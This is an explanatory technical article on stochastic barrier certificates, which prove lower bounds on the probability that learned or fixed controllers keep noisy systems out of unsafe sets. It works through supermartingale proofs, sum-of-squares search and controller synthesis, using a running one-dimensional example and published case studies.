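# Barrier certificates for the safety of learned controllers in stochastic systems, and their transfer between systems

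## Safety probabilities, supermartingales and certificates

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves a lower bound on the probability that the system stays out of an unsafe set. Control engineers use these certificates for systems under random disturbance, such as a car in gusting wind or a robot with noisy sensors. By checking a few inequalities, each about a single time step, they can bound the probability of staying safe over many steps or, in some cases, for all future time.

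The method has become more important as engineers have begun to train controllers by machine learning, because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it should be safe. Engineers need to know how to find a certificate for a given system and controller, and when that certificate still holds after the controller, the dynamics or the noise has changed, or for a different system. Reuse matters in practice because proofs can take a long time. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) cites a case in which a computer produced certificates in about two minutes and then spent up to six hours, the time limit, trying to verify them.

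### The system and its safety probability

A discrete-time stochastic system moves in steps. Its state x(t) at step t is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and the next state follows the rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

Here u(t) is the control input and w(t) is the noise, a random disturbance that the usual theory assumes is independent from step to step and has the same distribution each time. A policy, or controller, is a rule π that chooses the input from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)), whose future depends only on its starting state and the noise. The definitions below are the same whether the policy is a textbook formula or a neural network. A deterministic system has no noise, so each starting state has exactly one future, which is either safe or unsafe.

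Safety needs two sets of states. A run may start anywhere in the initial set, and it must never enter the unsafe set. The finite-horizon safety probability for N steps is

the smallest value, over all starts x(0) in the initial set, of P(x(t) is outside the unsafe set for every t = 0, 1, …, N).

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses this worst-case form, which takes the safety probability from the least favourable initial state rather than averaging over initial states. The infinite-horizon safety probability covers all future steps instead of N. In both versions, a run fails if it enters the unsafe set within the horizon, even if it leaves one step later.

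A small system will serve as the running example:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t),

where w(t) is standard normal noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The initial set is |x| ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1. This is a closed loop whose policy is already fixed. One can picture an uncontrolled system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.1w(t) with the policy u(t) = −0.1x(t), which pulls the state a tenth of the way back to zero at every step. From x = 0.2 the next state averages 0.18, and only a noise value of 8.2 or more would carry it to 1 in one step, which in practice never happens. From x = 0.95 a noise value above 1.45 is enough, and that has a probability of about 7%. The danger therefore comes from several pushes in the same direction.

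Mathiesen and colleagues remark that when the noise is unbounded, the probability of eventually entering an unsafe region is 1. This holds for the running example. The safest state is zero, but even from there a noise value beyond ±10 sends the system into the unsafe set in one step. The probability of such a value is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, and the one-step risk is larger from every other safe state. The probability of surviving t steps is therefore at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The system is very safe over a hundred steps, but its infinite-horizon safety probability is zero, so only finite-horizon claims about it are worth making.

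Bounded noise can make the infinite-horizon safety probability positive, but only if the bound is tight enough. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that takes values in a known bounded set and can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. They prove that some start has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a region that no possible noise value can push the state out of. If the noise in the running example could never exceed 0.9 in size, |x| ≤ 0.9 would be such a region, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and every run from the initial set would be safe forever. If the limit were instead 3, which a standard normal variable exceeds in size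 only about once in 370 draws, repeated noise values near 3 would drive the state towards 3. No invariant region would then fit between −1 and 1, and the infinite-horizon safety probability would again be zero.

Published infinite-horizon bounds for systems with normal noise need careful reading. Oumer and colleagues follow a common convention: if a run would leave a chosen state set, they freeze it at its last state inside the set. A run that would leave before touching the unsafe set therefore counts as safe forever. The resulting bound is correct for this "stopped process" but doesn't cover what the real system does after it leaves the set.

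### From Markov's inequality to Ville's

Computing a safety probability exactly is usually infeasible, because it requires following the distribution of the state through many nonlinear steps. Certificates avoid this by using averages over one step. These averages are written as conditional expectations, where E[Y | x(t)] is the average of a quantity Y over future noise, given the current state x(t). In the running example the noise averages zero, so E[x(t+1) | x(t)] = 0.9x(t). If the current state is 0.5, the next state is 0.45 on average.

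Markov's inequality turns an average into a probability. For a random quantity X that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

If a nonnegative X averages 1, then X can be 2 or more in at most half of all cases, because those cases alone would bring the average to 1. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, give an example that meets the bound exactly, in which X is 0 or 2 with probability one half each, so the mean is 1 and P(X ≥ 2) = 1/2. They also note that equality requires X to take only the values zero and the threshold. Values between these two, and any excess above the threshold, raise the mean without raising the probability, which makes the bound loose.

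Markov's inequality concerns a single moment, whereas safety concerns every moment up to the horizon. Adding up a separate Markov bound for each step gives a poor result: a 5% bound at each of 100 steps adds up to 500%. A better route uses supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random process M(0), M(1), M(2), … whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value:

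E[M(t+1) | the past up to t] ≤ M(t).

If the two sides are always equal, the process is a martingale. The standard example of a supermartingale is a gambler's wealth in a game with fair or unfavourable odds. In *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, Williams (2026) uses this example to compare statistical models of nerve-cell activity. A bettor uses one model to bet on the data at prices calculated from a baseline model. If the baseline is the true model, the bettor's wealth is a martingale.

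Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that is never negative satisfies

P(M(t) ≥ a for some t ≥ 0) ≤ E[M(0)]/a.

Markov's inequality gives the same right-hand side for the starting value alone, but the left-hand side here covers all time, so *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) describes the result as a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, however long the game goes on.

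Betting double or nothing on a fair coin shows how tight Ville's bound is. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which doubles with each win and drops to zero at the first loss. Reaching 16 takes four wins in a row, which has probability 1/16, exactly Ville's bound. Reaching at least 20 takes five wins, which has probability 1/32, or about 3%, while the bound is 5%. The bound is loose here because the wealth jumps from 16 to 32, overshooting the threshold.

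The proof, as Ramdas and Manole set it out, takes three steps:

- Let the gambler stop when the wealth first reaches a, or at round m if that comes sooner.
- No stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the average wealth at the stop is at most the average starting wealth. This is Doob's optional stopping theorem.
- Markov's inequality, applied to the wealth at the stop, bounds the probability of having reached a by round m by E[M(0)]/a. Since m does not appear in the bound, m can grow without limit.

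Suppose the certificate is a nonnegative function B of the state that is at most 0.05 on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and that does not grow on average while the run is safe. To enter the unsafe set, a run must raise B from at most 0.05 to at least 1, and by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most 5%. Finite-horizon versions also allow B to grow a little at each step and increase the final bound to account for that growth.

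### What a certificate adds to testing

The failure rate can also be estimated by simulating the system many times and counting failures. Suppose 10,000 independent runs are all safe. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.0003. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.0003. That is an excellent result for many purposes, and the calculation is simple.

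However, the number applies to the average over the start states that the tester sampled, while the safety probability depends on the worst one. If one start in 10,000 lies in a small pocket from which the system always fails, the worst-case safety probability is zero, but 10,000 random starts will all miss the pocket about 37% of the time. The number also holds only for the length of the simulated runs, which Wu, Ong and Xue name as the weakness of statistical methods. And it holds only for the system that the tester ran, so it no longer applies once an engineer retrains the policy.

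A certificate covers every start in the initial set because its inequalities hold at every state, not just at sampled ones. Where the infinite-horizon conditions can be met, it also covers runs of any length. It still depends on the system, but the dependence is explicit because the inequalities contain f, the policy and the noise distribution. An engineer who changes one of these therefore knows which inequality to check again.

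Testing has some advantages over certification. Tests on real hardware need no model, whereas a certificate depends on the accuracy of the equations and noise distribution it assumes. A certified bound can also be far too pessimistic. The system may still be very safe even if the search for a certificate fails or yields a lower bound of zero on the safety probability.

### Safety probability and confidence

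The test result above contains two different probabilities. The failure rate of 0.0003 is an upper limit on how often future runs of the system fail because of noise. The 95% is how often this kind of test gives a correct limit when it is repeated with new samples. A certificate for a system with known dynamics and a known noise distribution has only the first kind of probability, because its proof uses no sampled data. If the proof does use sampled data, the certificate has the second kind as well.

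The two stand one inside the other in Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The dynamics are known, the noise distribution is not, and a procedure uses M recorded noise values to build a certificate, which it then accepts or rejects. The guarantee has the form

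With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, if the procedure accepts, then the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε over future noise.

The inner probability, 1 − ε, is the safety probability, and the outer one, 1 − δ, is the confidence. The safety probability concerns the noise, which is new in every run, while the confidence concerns the sample, which the engineer draws only once. If a thousand robots rely on one certificate and its sample was misleading, all of them have a faulty guarantee, and more runs will not average out the error.

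A δ of 0.05 means that the procedure accepts a wrong certificate for at most 5% of all sample sets. The share of accepted certificates that are wrong can be much higher. For example, if the procedure accepts only one sample set in ten and half of those acceptances are wrong, wrong acceptances occur for 5% of all sample sets and the guarantee still holds.

The two probabilities differ in price as well. For certificates with m adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, Wu and colleagues show that

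M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough. In this formula ε is the risk per step, and the guarantee for k steps is a safety probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Take m = 10 and ε = 0.001, which gives about 90% safety over 100 steps. A confidence of 95% then takes about 26,000 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about 47,600, less than twice as many, while cutting the risk per step to 0.0001 at the original 95% takes about 260,000. Near-certainty about the proof is cheap by comparison, and most of the data go into the safety probability itself.

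## From Kushner's inequality to barrier certificates, 1967 to 2012

Ville's inequality applies to any nonnegative supermartingale, but it does not show how to find one for a particular system. In the 1960s, Harold Kushner, a control theorist at Brown University, showed how to build one from a function of the system's state. Kushner (1967), *Stochastic stability and control*, is a book-length account of the theory, and Kushner (1974), *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, restates its main results for economists.

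### Lyapunov functions under noise

Kushner started from the Lyapunov function, a standard tool for deterministic systems. A Lyapunov function V gives each state x a nonnegative number that never rises from one step to the next, so V(f(x)) ≤ V(x), where f(x) is the state that follows x. If a deterministic run starts where V is below some level λ, V therefore stays below λ forever.

In a stochastic system a large noise value can raise V, so Kushner required only that V not rise on average:

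E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ V(x(t)).

The numbers V(x(0)), V(x(1)), … then form a nonnegative supermartingale, which gives the infinite-horizon bound

P(V(x(t)) ≥ λ for some t ≥ 0) ≤ V(x(0))/λ.

For the bound to be correct, the one-step inequality only needs to hold at states where V is below λ, because what the system does after crossing λ doesn't change the fact that it crossed. Kushner also remarked that the one-step inequality alone can't give a better bound, because this one is exact in some cases. Improving the bound requires a V that fits the system better.

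He showed how much the choice of V matters by trying powers of |x| on a system that multiplies its state by a random factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9 + 0.1w, with w standard normal, this is the running example with noise proportional to the state. A run starts at |x| ≤ 0.2 and fails if it reaches |x| ≥ 1. On average x² shrinks to 0.82x² in one step, so V = x² bounds the failure probability by 0.2² = 0.04 for all future time. V = x⁴ lowers the bound to 0.0016. Every even power up to 20 gives a valid bound, and x²⁰ gives about 10⁻¹⁴. At power 22, rare large factors make V grow on average, so the argument no longer gives a bound.

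Such strong infinite-horizon bounds are possible here because the noise fades as the state approaches zero. Kushner did not expect this to be common. He gave the example of a market price that would never settle down because random variations in manufacturing disturb it.

### Barrier certificates

Kushner's inequality bounds the probability of reaching a high level of V, but an unsafe set, such as a wall or another vehicle, may not match the levels of a convenient V. The inequality also gives no method for finding V. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2004) dealt with both problems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Their function only has to be low on the initial set and high on the unsafe set, and for polynomial systems a computer can search for it by convex optimization. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007),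 by the same researchers, presents the stochastic method alongside a deterministic one. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), sets out the proofs.

In the deterministic version, B is at most zero on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set, and never increases along a trajectory. No trajectory can then reach the unsafe set from the initial set, and the states where B = 0 form the barrier that gives the method its name. With unbounded noise, this test nearly always fails because some sequence of disturbances leads to the unsafe set. The stochastic version therefore limits the expected value of B to bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

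Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas worked in continuous time, where a stochastic differential equation describes the system:

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dw.

Here f is the drift, w is a Wiener process (the continuous-time counterpart of adding independent normal noise at every step), and g sets the strength of the noise. There is no next step over which to average B, so its average rate of change takes that place. This rate is the generator of the process applied to B. For a one-dimensional state it equals

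AB(x) = B′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²B″(x).

The first term is the change due to the drift, and the second is the change due to the noise. The noise pushes the state up and down equally, but it still raises the average of B wherever B curves upwards, because a push towards higher values of B increases B by more than the opposite push decreases it.

The certificate B must satisfy B ≥ 0 and AB ≤ 0 throughout a bounded state set, B ≤ γ on the initial set, and B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set. The stopped process, which freezes when it leaves the state set, then has probability at most γ of ever reaching the unsafe set.

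Prajna tested the method on a damped nonlinear spring with random forcing. Runs start near position −2 at rest, and a velocity of 2.25 or more is unsafe. Without noise the system is safe. With a noise strength of 0.1, a certificate of degree 4 bounded the failure probability by 0.824, and raising the degree to 10 lowered the bound to 0.157. With a noise strength of 0.5, degree 4 gave a useless bound of 1, and degree 10 lowered it only to 0.771. The state set excludes a disc of radius 0.5 around the resting point, and a run that reaches the disc freezes there and counts as safe from then on. The "for all time" bounds therefore don't cover what the system might do after reaching the disc.

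### The discrete-time conditions and their proof

For the discrete-time systems x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t)) that most later work considers, with the policy already built into f, Oumer and colleagues state the certificate as four conditions. Let X be the state set. For some γ between 0 and 1, the function B must satisfy

- nonnegativity: B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X;
- the initial condition: B(x) ≤ γ for every x in the initial set;
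- the unsafe condition: B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set;
- the expectation condition: E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ B(x) for every x in X outside the unsafe set.

These conditions imply an infinite-horizon safety probability of at least 1 − γ for the stopped process. The proof runs as follows.

1. Pick any start x(0) in the initial set and follow the run, but stop it as soon as it enters the unsafe set or would leave X. A stopped run keeps its state forever. Let M(t) be the value of B at step t of this stopped run.
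2. M(t) is never negative, because the stopped run always stays in X and B is nonnegative there.
3. M is a supermartingale. While the run is moving, the expectation condition gives E[M(t+1) | the past] ≤ M(t). Once it has stopped, M(t+1) = M(t).
4. If the run enters the unsafe set at some step, M is at least 1 from that step on, by the unsafe condition.
5. Ville's inequality with threshold 1 gives P(M(t) ≥ 1 for some t) ≤ M(0) = B(x(0)), and the initial condition gives B(x(0)) ≤ γ.

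The probability of entering the unsafe set is therefore at most γ from every state in the initial set. The constant function B = 1 always meets all four conditions with γ = 1, but its lower bound on the probability of staying safe is zero, so the difficulty is finding a certificate with a small γ.

Stopping at the unsafe set does not weaken the result, since the run has already failed, but stopping at the edge of X does restrict it. The proof requires this restriction because the conditions cover only states in X. Beyond X the function B could be negative or grow without limit, and the supermartingale argument would fail. In continuous time the path cannot jump, so Prajna freezes the run at the boundary point where it leaves. A discrete-time run can land far outside X in a single step, so Oumer and colleagues freeze it at its last state inside.

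This convention also changes the expectation condition, which must hold for the system with the freezing rule included. If B is small outside X, jumps out of X lower the average of B for the original system, while the frozen process keeps the higher value of B from before the jump. The original system could therefore satisfy the inequality when the frozen process does not.

*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) avoids the issue by treating every state outside the safe set as unsafe and requiring B to be nonnegative everywhere. Leaving the safe set then counts as failure, and the bound applies to the real system. The running example has this form, because its unsafe set |x| ≥ 1 contains everything outside the safe interval.

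### Noise that never fades

If every exit counts as a failure, the infinite-horizon safety probability can be zero when the noise is unbounded and does not weaken near the resting point. It is zero for the running example, so no certificate can prove a positive lower bound on it.

No choice of B can change this, because B(x) is at least the probability of ever failing from x, by the proof above. That probability is 1 here, so γ is 1 and the bound is zero. The same holds for any system whose risk of leaving the safe set at each step stays above some fixed positive level.

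Chen, Li and Yin (2025) write in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* that research moved on to finite horizons because infinite-horizon safety is hard to achieve for most practical systems.

### The finite-horizon bound

For a finite horizon, B may grow a little on average. The expectation condition becomes

E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe x,

where c ≥ 0 is a constant. Engineers call this the c-martingale condition. Over N steps, B can gain at most cN on average, and a correction for this gain restores the supermartingale. Define

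M(t) = B(x(t)) + c(N − t) for t = 0, 1, …, N,

and again stop the state when it enters the unsafe set. Each step may add c to the average of B, but it also removes c from the second term, so M does not grow on average. It is nonnegative up to step N, and it is at least 1 when the run enters the unsafe set. Its starting value is at most γ + cN. Ville's inequality then gives

P(the run stays safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (γ + cN).

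Mazouz and colleagues prove a more general version without supermartingales. Let F_k(x) be the probability that a run from x fails within k steps. F_0 is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most B. If F_{k−1} ≤ B + (k − 1)c everywhere, then averaging over the next state and using the c-martingale condition gives F_k ≤ B + kc at every safe state. The same bound holds at unsafe states because B is at least 1 there. By induction, B + kc is an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

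Kushner derived finite-time bounds in the 1960s. *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Steinhardt and Tedrake, 2011; journal version 2012) turned the idea into a computational method for robots with limited sensors. The method bounds the probability that a continuous-time stochastic system leaves a given region within a finite time. Under the continuous-time c-martingale condition, AB ≤ c, the failure probability up to time T is at most γ + cT.

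### Certificates for the running example

The running example is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t), with initial set |x| ≤ 0.2 and unsafe set |x| ≥ 1. Try B(x) = x². It is nonnegative, at least 1 on the unsafe set, and at most γ = 0.04 on the initial set. Since w has mean 0 and variance 1,

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = 0.81x² + 0.01.

The average growth is 0.01 − 0.19x², which is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.01. For N = 20 steps the bound is 1 − (0.04 + 0.2) = 0.76. The growth is positive only for |x| below about 0.23, because farther out the pull towards zero outweighs the noise. The bound still subtracts the full 0.01 for every step, wherever the system is.

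B(x) = x⁴ does better because it is much flatter near zero, where the system spends most of its time. The initial set now gives γ = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The fourth moment of w is 3, so

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = 0.6561x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003.

The growth is largest at |x| ≈ 0.27, where it equals c ≈ 0.00202. The 20-step bound rises to 1 − (0.0016 + 0.0403) ≈ 0.958. The certificate is also informative over a longer horizon, since the bound reaches zero after about 495 steps with x⁴, compared with 96 with x².

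| B(x) | γ | c | Safety over 20 steps is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| x⁴ | 0.0016 | 0.00202 | 0.958 |
| x⁶ | 0.000064 | 0.00120 | 0.976 |
| x⁸ | 0.0000026 | 0.00105 | 0.979 |
| x¹⁰ | 0.0000001 | 0.00120 | 0.976 |
| exp(8(x² − 1)) | 0.00046 | 0.000052 | 0.9985 |

The bounds from the powers follow Kushner's pattern, improving up to a point and then getting worse. The last row uses an exponential function, the type of barrier that Steinhardt and Tedrake searched for, and it lowers the proven bound on the failure probability from about 2% to 0.15%. All six bounds hold for the same system, whose true 20-step safety probability is above 0.999.

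The formula 1 − (γ + cN) also gives a weaker bound than a certificate can support. The function x² satisfies a stronger inequality than the c-martingale condition, since 0.81x² + 0.01 is at most 0.99x² + 0.01. Chen and colleagues review a general lemma that uses a factor below 1, such as the 0.99 here. For B = x², it gives a safety probability of at least 0.96 × 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.785 at 20 steps. At 100 steps the bound is still 0.35, while the simpler formula gives no guarantee.

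### Searching with sums of squares

Certificates like these are too hard to guess for a system with six state variables, so Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas automated the search with sum-of-squares (SOS) programming. The engineer fixes a template, for example all polynomials of degree four, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet the conditions. Each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative, either everywhere or on a given set. Testing nonnegativity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. SOS programming instead requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which ensures that it cannot be negative. This requirement is stricter than nonnegativity, but a computer can check it efficiently.

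For B = x⁴ in the running example, the squares are short enough to write down. The c-martingale condition requires c + B(x) − E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] to be nonnegative, and with c ≈ 0.00202 this polynomial is

0.3439x⁴ − 0.0486x² + 0.00172 ≈ 0.3439(x² − 0.0707)².

The unsafe condition only has to hold on part of the line. For such cases the method describes the set by a polynomial inequality and adds a multiplier. The unsafe set is where x² − 1 ≥ 0, and

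x⁴ − 1 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x² − 1).

The square is never negative, and the last term, whose multiplier is the constant 2, is nonnegative on the unsafe set, so B ≥ 1 there. On the initial set, where 0.04 − x² ≥ 0, the identity 0.0016 − x⁴ = (x² + 0.04)(0.04 − x²) proves B ≤ 0.0016. The multiplier here is x² + 0.04, itself a sum of squares. B is nonnegative because x⁴ = (x²)², so anyone can check this proof of safety with school algebra.

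To find the squares automatically, the solver writes a polynomial p as

p(x) = z(x)ᵀQz(x),

where z(x) lists all monomials up to half the degree of p, and Q is a symmetric matrix, the Gram matrix. For a quartic in one variable, z(x) = (1, x, x²). Several matrices Q produce the same polynomial, because x² can arise as x times x or as 1 times x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when one of these matrices is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist.

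The same program can also search for B. With a fixed controller, the unknown coefficients of B and the multipliers, along with γ and c, enter the conditions linearly, so the problem stays convex and any local optimum is global. The solver minimizes γ + cN for the chosen horizon N. In the running example, it can combine powers of x in the form bx² + (1 − b)x⁴. The best choice for 20 steps is b ≈ 0.06, which raises the bound from 0.958 to 0.960. If the controller is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of B and the problem is no longer convex.

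### What the search assumes and what it costs

The method needs polynomial dynamics, so that B(f(x, w)) is again a polynomial. Most neural-network policies violate this requirement. The initial, safe and unsafe sets must be semialgebraic (described by polynomial inequalities). The moments of the noise (the averages of w, w², w³ and so on) must be known, because they become coefficients in the expectation condition. A degree-four certificate for the running example needs the first four moments.

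Prajna describes two ways to handle non-polynomial dynamics. An engineer can approximate the dynamics by a polynomial and treat the approximation error as an additional disturbance, which makes the result more conservative. Sometimes a change of variables gives an exact polynomial system instead. For example, substituting y = eˣ turns the deterministic equation dx/dt = eˣ into dy/dt = y².

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The two properties are equivalent for polynomials in one variable, quadratics in any number of variables, and quartics in two variables. Other cases have exceptions, such as Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. The solver can therefore miss a valid certificate even when the template contains one.

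More often the template is too small. Oumer and colleagues consider the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t), with initial states between 2 and 2.3 and an unsafe set between 1.6 and 1.9. The system is almost perfectly safe, because the first step takes the state to between about 1 and 1.15, well past the unsafe set, and landing in that set would take a noise value of about 9 or more. But the best certificate of degree 3 proved a lower bound of only 0.006 on the infinite-horizon safety probability of the stopped process. Degree 6 raised the bound to 0.108, and degree 10 to 0.389. The polynomial has to be at least 1 on the unsafe set and low on the nearby initial set, and low-degree polynomials cannot rise that steeply. For deterministic continuous-time systems, Prajna proved under some technical assumptions that every safe system has a barrier certificate, but the theorem does not limit how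 complicated the function may be.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the degree. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Its Gram matrix has C(n + d/2, d/2) rows. The table lists the number of coefficients of B and the number of distinct entries in one Gram matrix for a polynomial of the same degree.

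| State variables | Coefficients, degree 4 | Gram entries, degree 4 | Coefficients, degree 6 | Gram entries, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 55 |
| 6 | 210 | 406 | 924 | 3,570 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 2,211 | 8,008 | 41,041 |
| 20 | 10,626 | 26,796 | 230,230 | 1,569,106 |

For a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of variables. Prajna considered this an advantage over methods whose computation grows exponentially with the size of the system. He recommended starting with a low degree and raising it only when the search fails.

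Discrete time also makes the computation larger, because the expectation condition contains B(f(x, w)), and substituting f into B multiplies their degrees. With ten state variables, cubic dynamics and a certificate of degree 4, that polynomial has degree 12, and its Gram matrix has about 32 million distinct entries. In continuous time, the drift term B′f has degree 3 + 3 = 6, and if the noise strength is constant, the corresponding matrix has 41,041 distinct entries.

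## Searching for a controller and its certificate together, 2019 to 2023

In the searches described so far, the engineer supplies a finished policy and the solver looks only for B. From 2019, several groups searched for the policy and B together, to find a policy they could prove safe.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, define what such a search has to find in a discrete-time stochastic system. A control barrier certificate is a nonnegative function B such that every state x has at least one input u with

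E[B(f(x, u, w))] ≤ B(x) + c.

A policy that picks such an input at every state makes the closed loop satisfy the c-martingale condition. If B also meets the initial and unsafe conditions, the finite-horizon bound 1 − (γ + cN) follows as before.

### Why the joint search is not convex

Take the running example before anyone fixed its policy, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.1w(t), and look for a policy u = −kx and a certificate B = bx² at the same time. The expected next value is

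E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = b(1 − k)²x² + 0.01b.

This is linear in b when k is fixed, as a convex solver requires. If k is also unknown, b multiplies powers of k. Larger templates produce many such products because the search composes the certificate with the policy.

Searching for a policy and its certificate together is an inherently nonconvex problem. Suppose a car is heading for a post in the middle of the road. Steering left and steering right are both safe, and each has a certificate. In a convex problem the average of two solutions is also a solution, but the average of these two policies steers the car into the post. A solver that improves a policy and its certificate step by step can therefore get stuck at a local optimum.

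### Alternating between certificate and policy

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, split the problem into two convex halves. In continuous time their certificate must satisfy

AB(x) ≤ −αB(x) + β,

where A is the generator, and α and β are nonnegative constants. With α = 0 this is the c-martingale condition. If α is positive and β ≤ α, the probability of staying safe up to time T is at least (1 − γ)e^(−βT). This is the continuous-time counterpart of the lemma that improved the bound for x² in the running example.

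The policy enters AB only through the drift, so once B is fixed the condition is linear in the policy's coefficients. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Set the policy to zero and search for B. Since α multiplies B, the algorithm tries a grid of values for α.
2. Hold B fixed and find the polynomial policy with the smallest coefficients that satisfies the condition for the current β.
3. Recompute B for the new policy and compare the failure bound with the target. If the bound is too high, lower β, which demands stronger control. Otherwise raise β, and return to step 2.

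Santoyo and colleagues tried this on the noisy spring that Prajna had studied. Without control, their upper bound on the failure probability was 0.86 at a noise strength of 0.6 and 0.949 at 1.3. For both strengths, they found a quadratic policy that met the target of 0.10. These are finite-horizon bounds for the stopped process.

A second test used a one-dimensional system with the policy u = −kx. Raising the degree of the certificate, up to about 12, allowed a smaller k to meet the same target. A low-degree certificate gives a looser bound, so the search compensates with stronger feedback, which uses more control effort.

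In discrete time, fixing B during the alternation does not make the search for a controller convex, because B(f(x, u, w)) still contains powers of u. Santoyo and colleagues kept the problem convex by allowing only affine certificates, which are linear functions plus a constant. An affine function cannot be nonnegative everywhere unless it is constant, so they confined the state to a box and stopped any run that left it.

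This restriction leaves a gap in their discrete-time theorem, which averages B over the system's actual next state, even where that state lies outside the box and B is negative. Take x(t+1) = x(t) + 3w(t) on the box from 0 to 4, with starts up to 0.1, an unsafe set from 2 to 4, and B(x) = x/2. Every condition of the theorem holds with γ = 0.05 and no expected growth, so the failure probability should be at most 5%. But from x = 0.1, the probability of entering the unsafe set on the first step alone is about 17%. The expectation condition has to include the freezing rule, as Oumer and colleagues require. Santoyo and colleagues used affine certificates to reach a target of 0.10 over three steps for a population model, but that result is not proven until it passes the stricter check.

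Another way to avoid the joint search is to start from an existing controller. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, first compute a convex B for a closed loop described by a neural network, with normal noise added at each step. If the finite-horizon bound is too low, they hold B fixed and use linear programming to find corrections to the input. They apply these corrections only in the regions that contribute to the risk.

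### Choosing from a short list of inputs

If the controller has only a few inputs to choose from, the search doesn't need a template for the policy. Jagtap and colleagues require that, at every state, at least one input satisfies the inequality. Once they have found B, the policy can choose any input that satisfies it at the current state.

Jagtap and colleagues find B by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A solver computes coefficients that meet the conditions at a finite sample of states. A second search then looks for a state where the candidate fails. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the sample and runs the solver again. The loop may end with a certificate, end with a proof that the template contains none, or run forever. In their experiments the second search used numerical optimization, which can miss a violation, so they suggest interval methods for a rigorous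 final check.

Their first case study is a heated room. The temperature starts between 21 and 22 °C and has to stay between 20 and 23 °C for 50 five-minute steps, despite normally distributed noise. The heater valve can be closed, half open or fully open. CEGIS took about four minutes and returned a lower bound of 0.9766 on the safety probability.

Jagtap and colleagues then checked their approach with FAUST², a tool that divides the state space into cells and computes an interval for the probability of failure. For a policy from their method, the interval was 0.00036 to 0.00055, so the certified limit was at least 40 times the actual probability. FAUST² also produced a policy, which may change over time, with a failure probability of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The certificate search optimized the provable bound, and the policy it produced was far from the safest available.

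The second case study is lane keeping for a car at 10 metres per second, with four state variables and three possible steering speeds. The car has to stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre for 400 steps, or four seconds. After about 30 hours, the search found a lower bound of 0.8688 on the safety probability. The system was too large for FAUST², but 100,000 simulated runs gave a safety probability between 0.920 and 0.963. Most of the certified risk comes from the growth term cN, which is 0.1, while γ ≈ 0.031.

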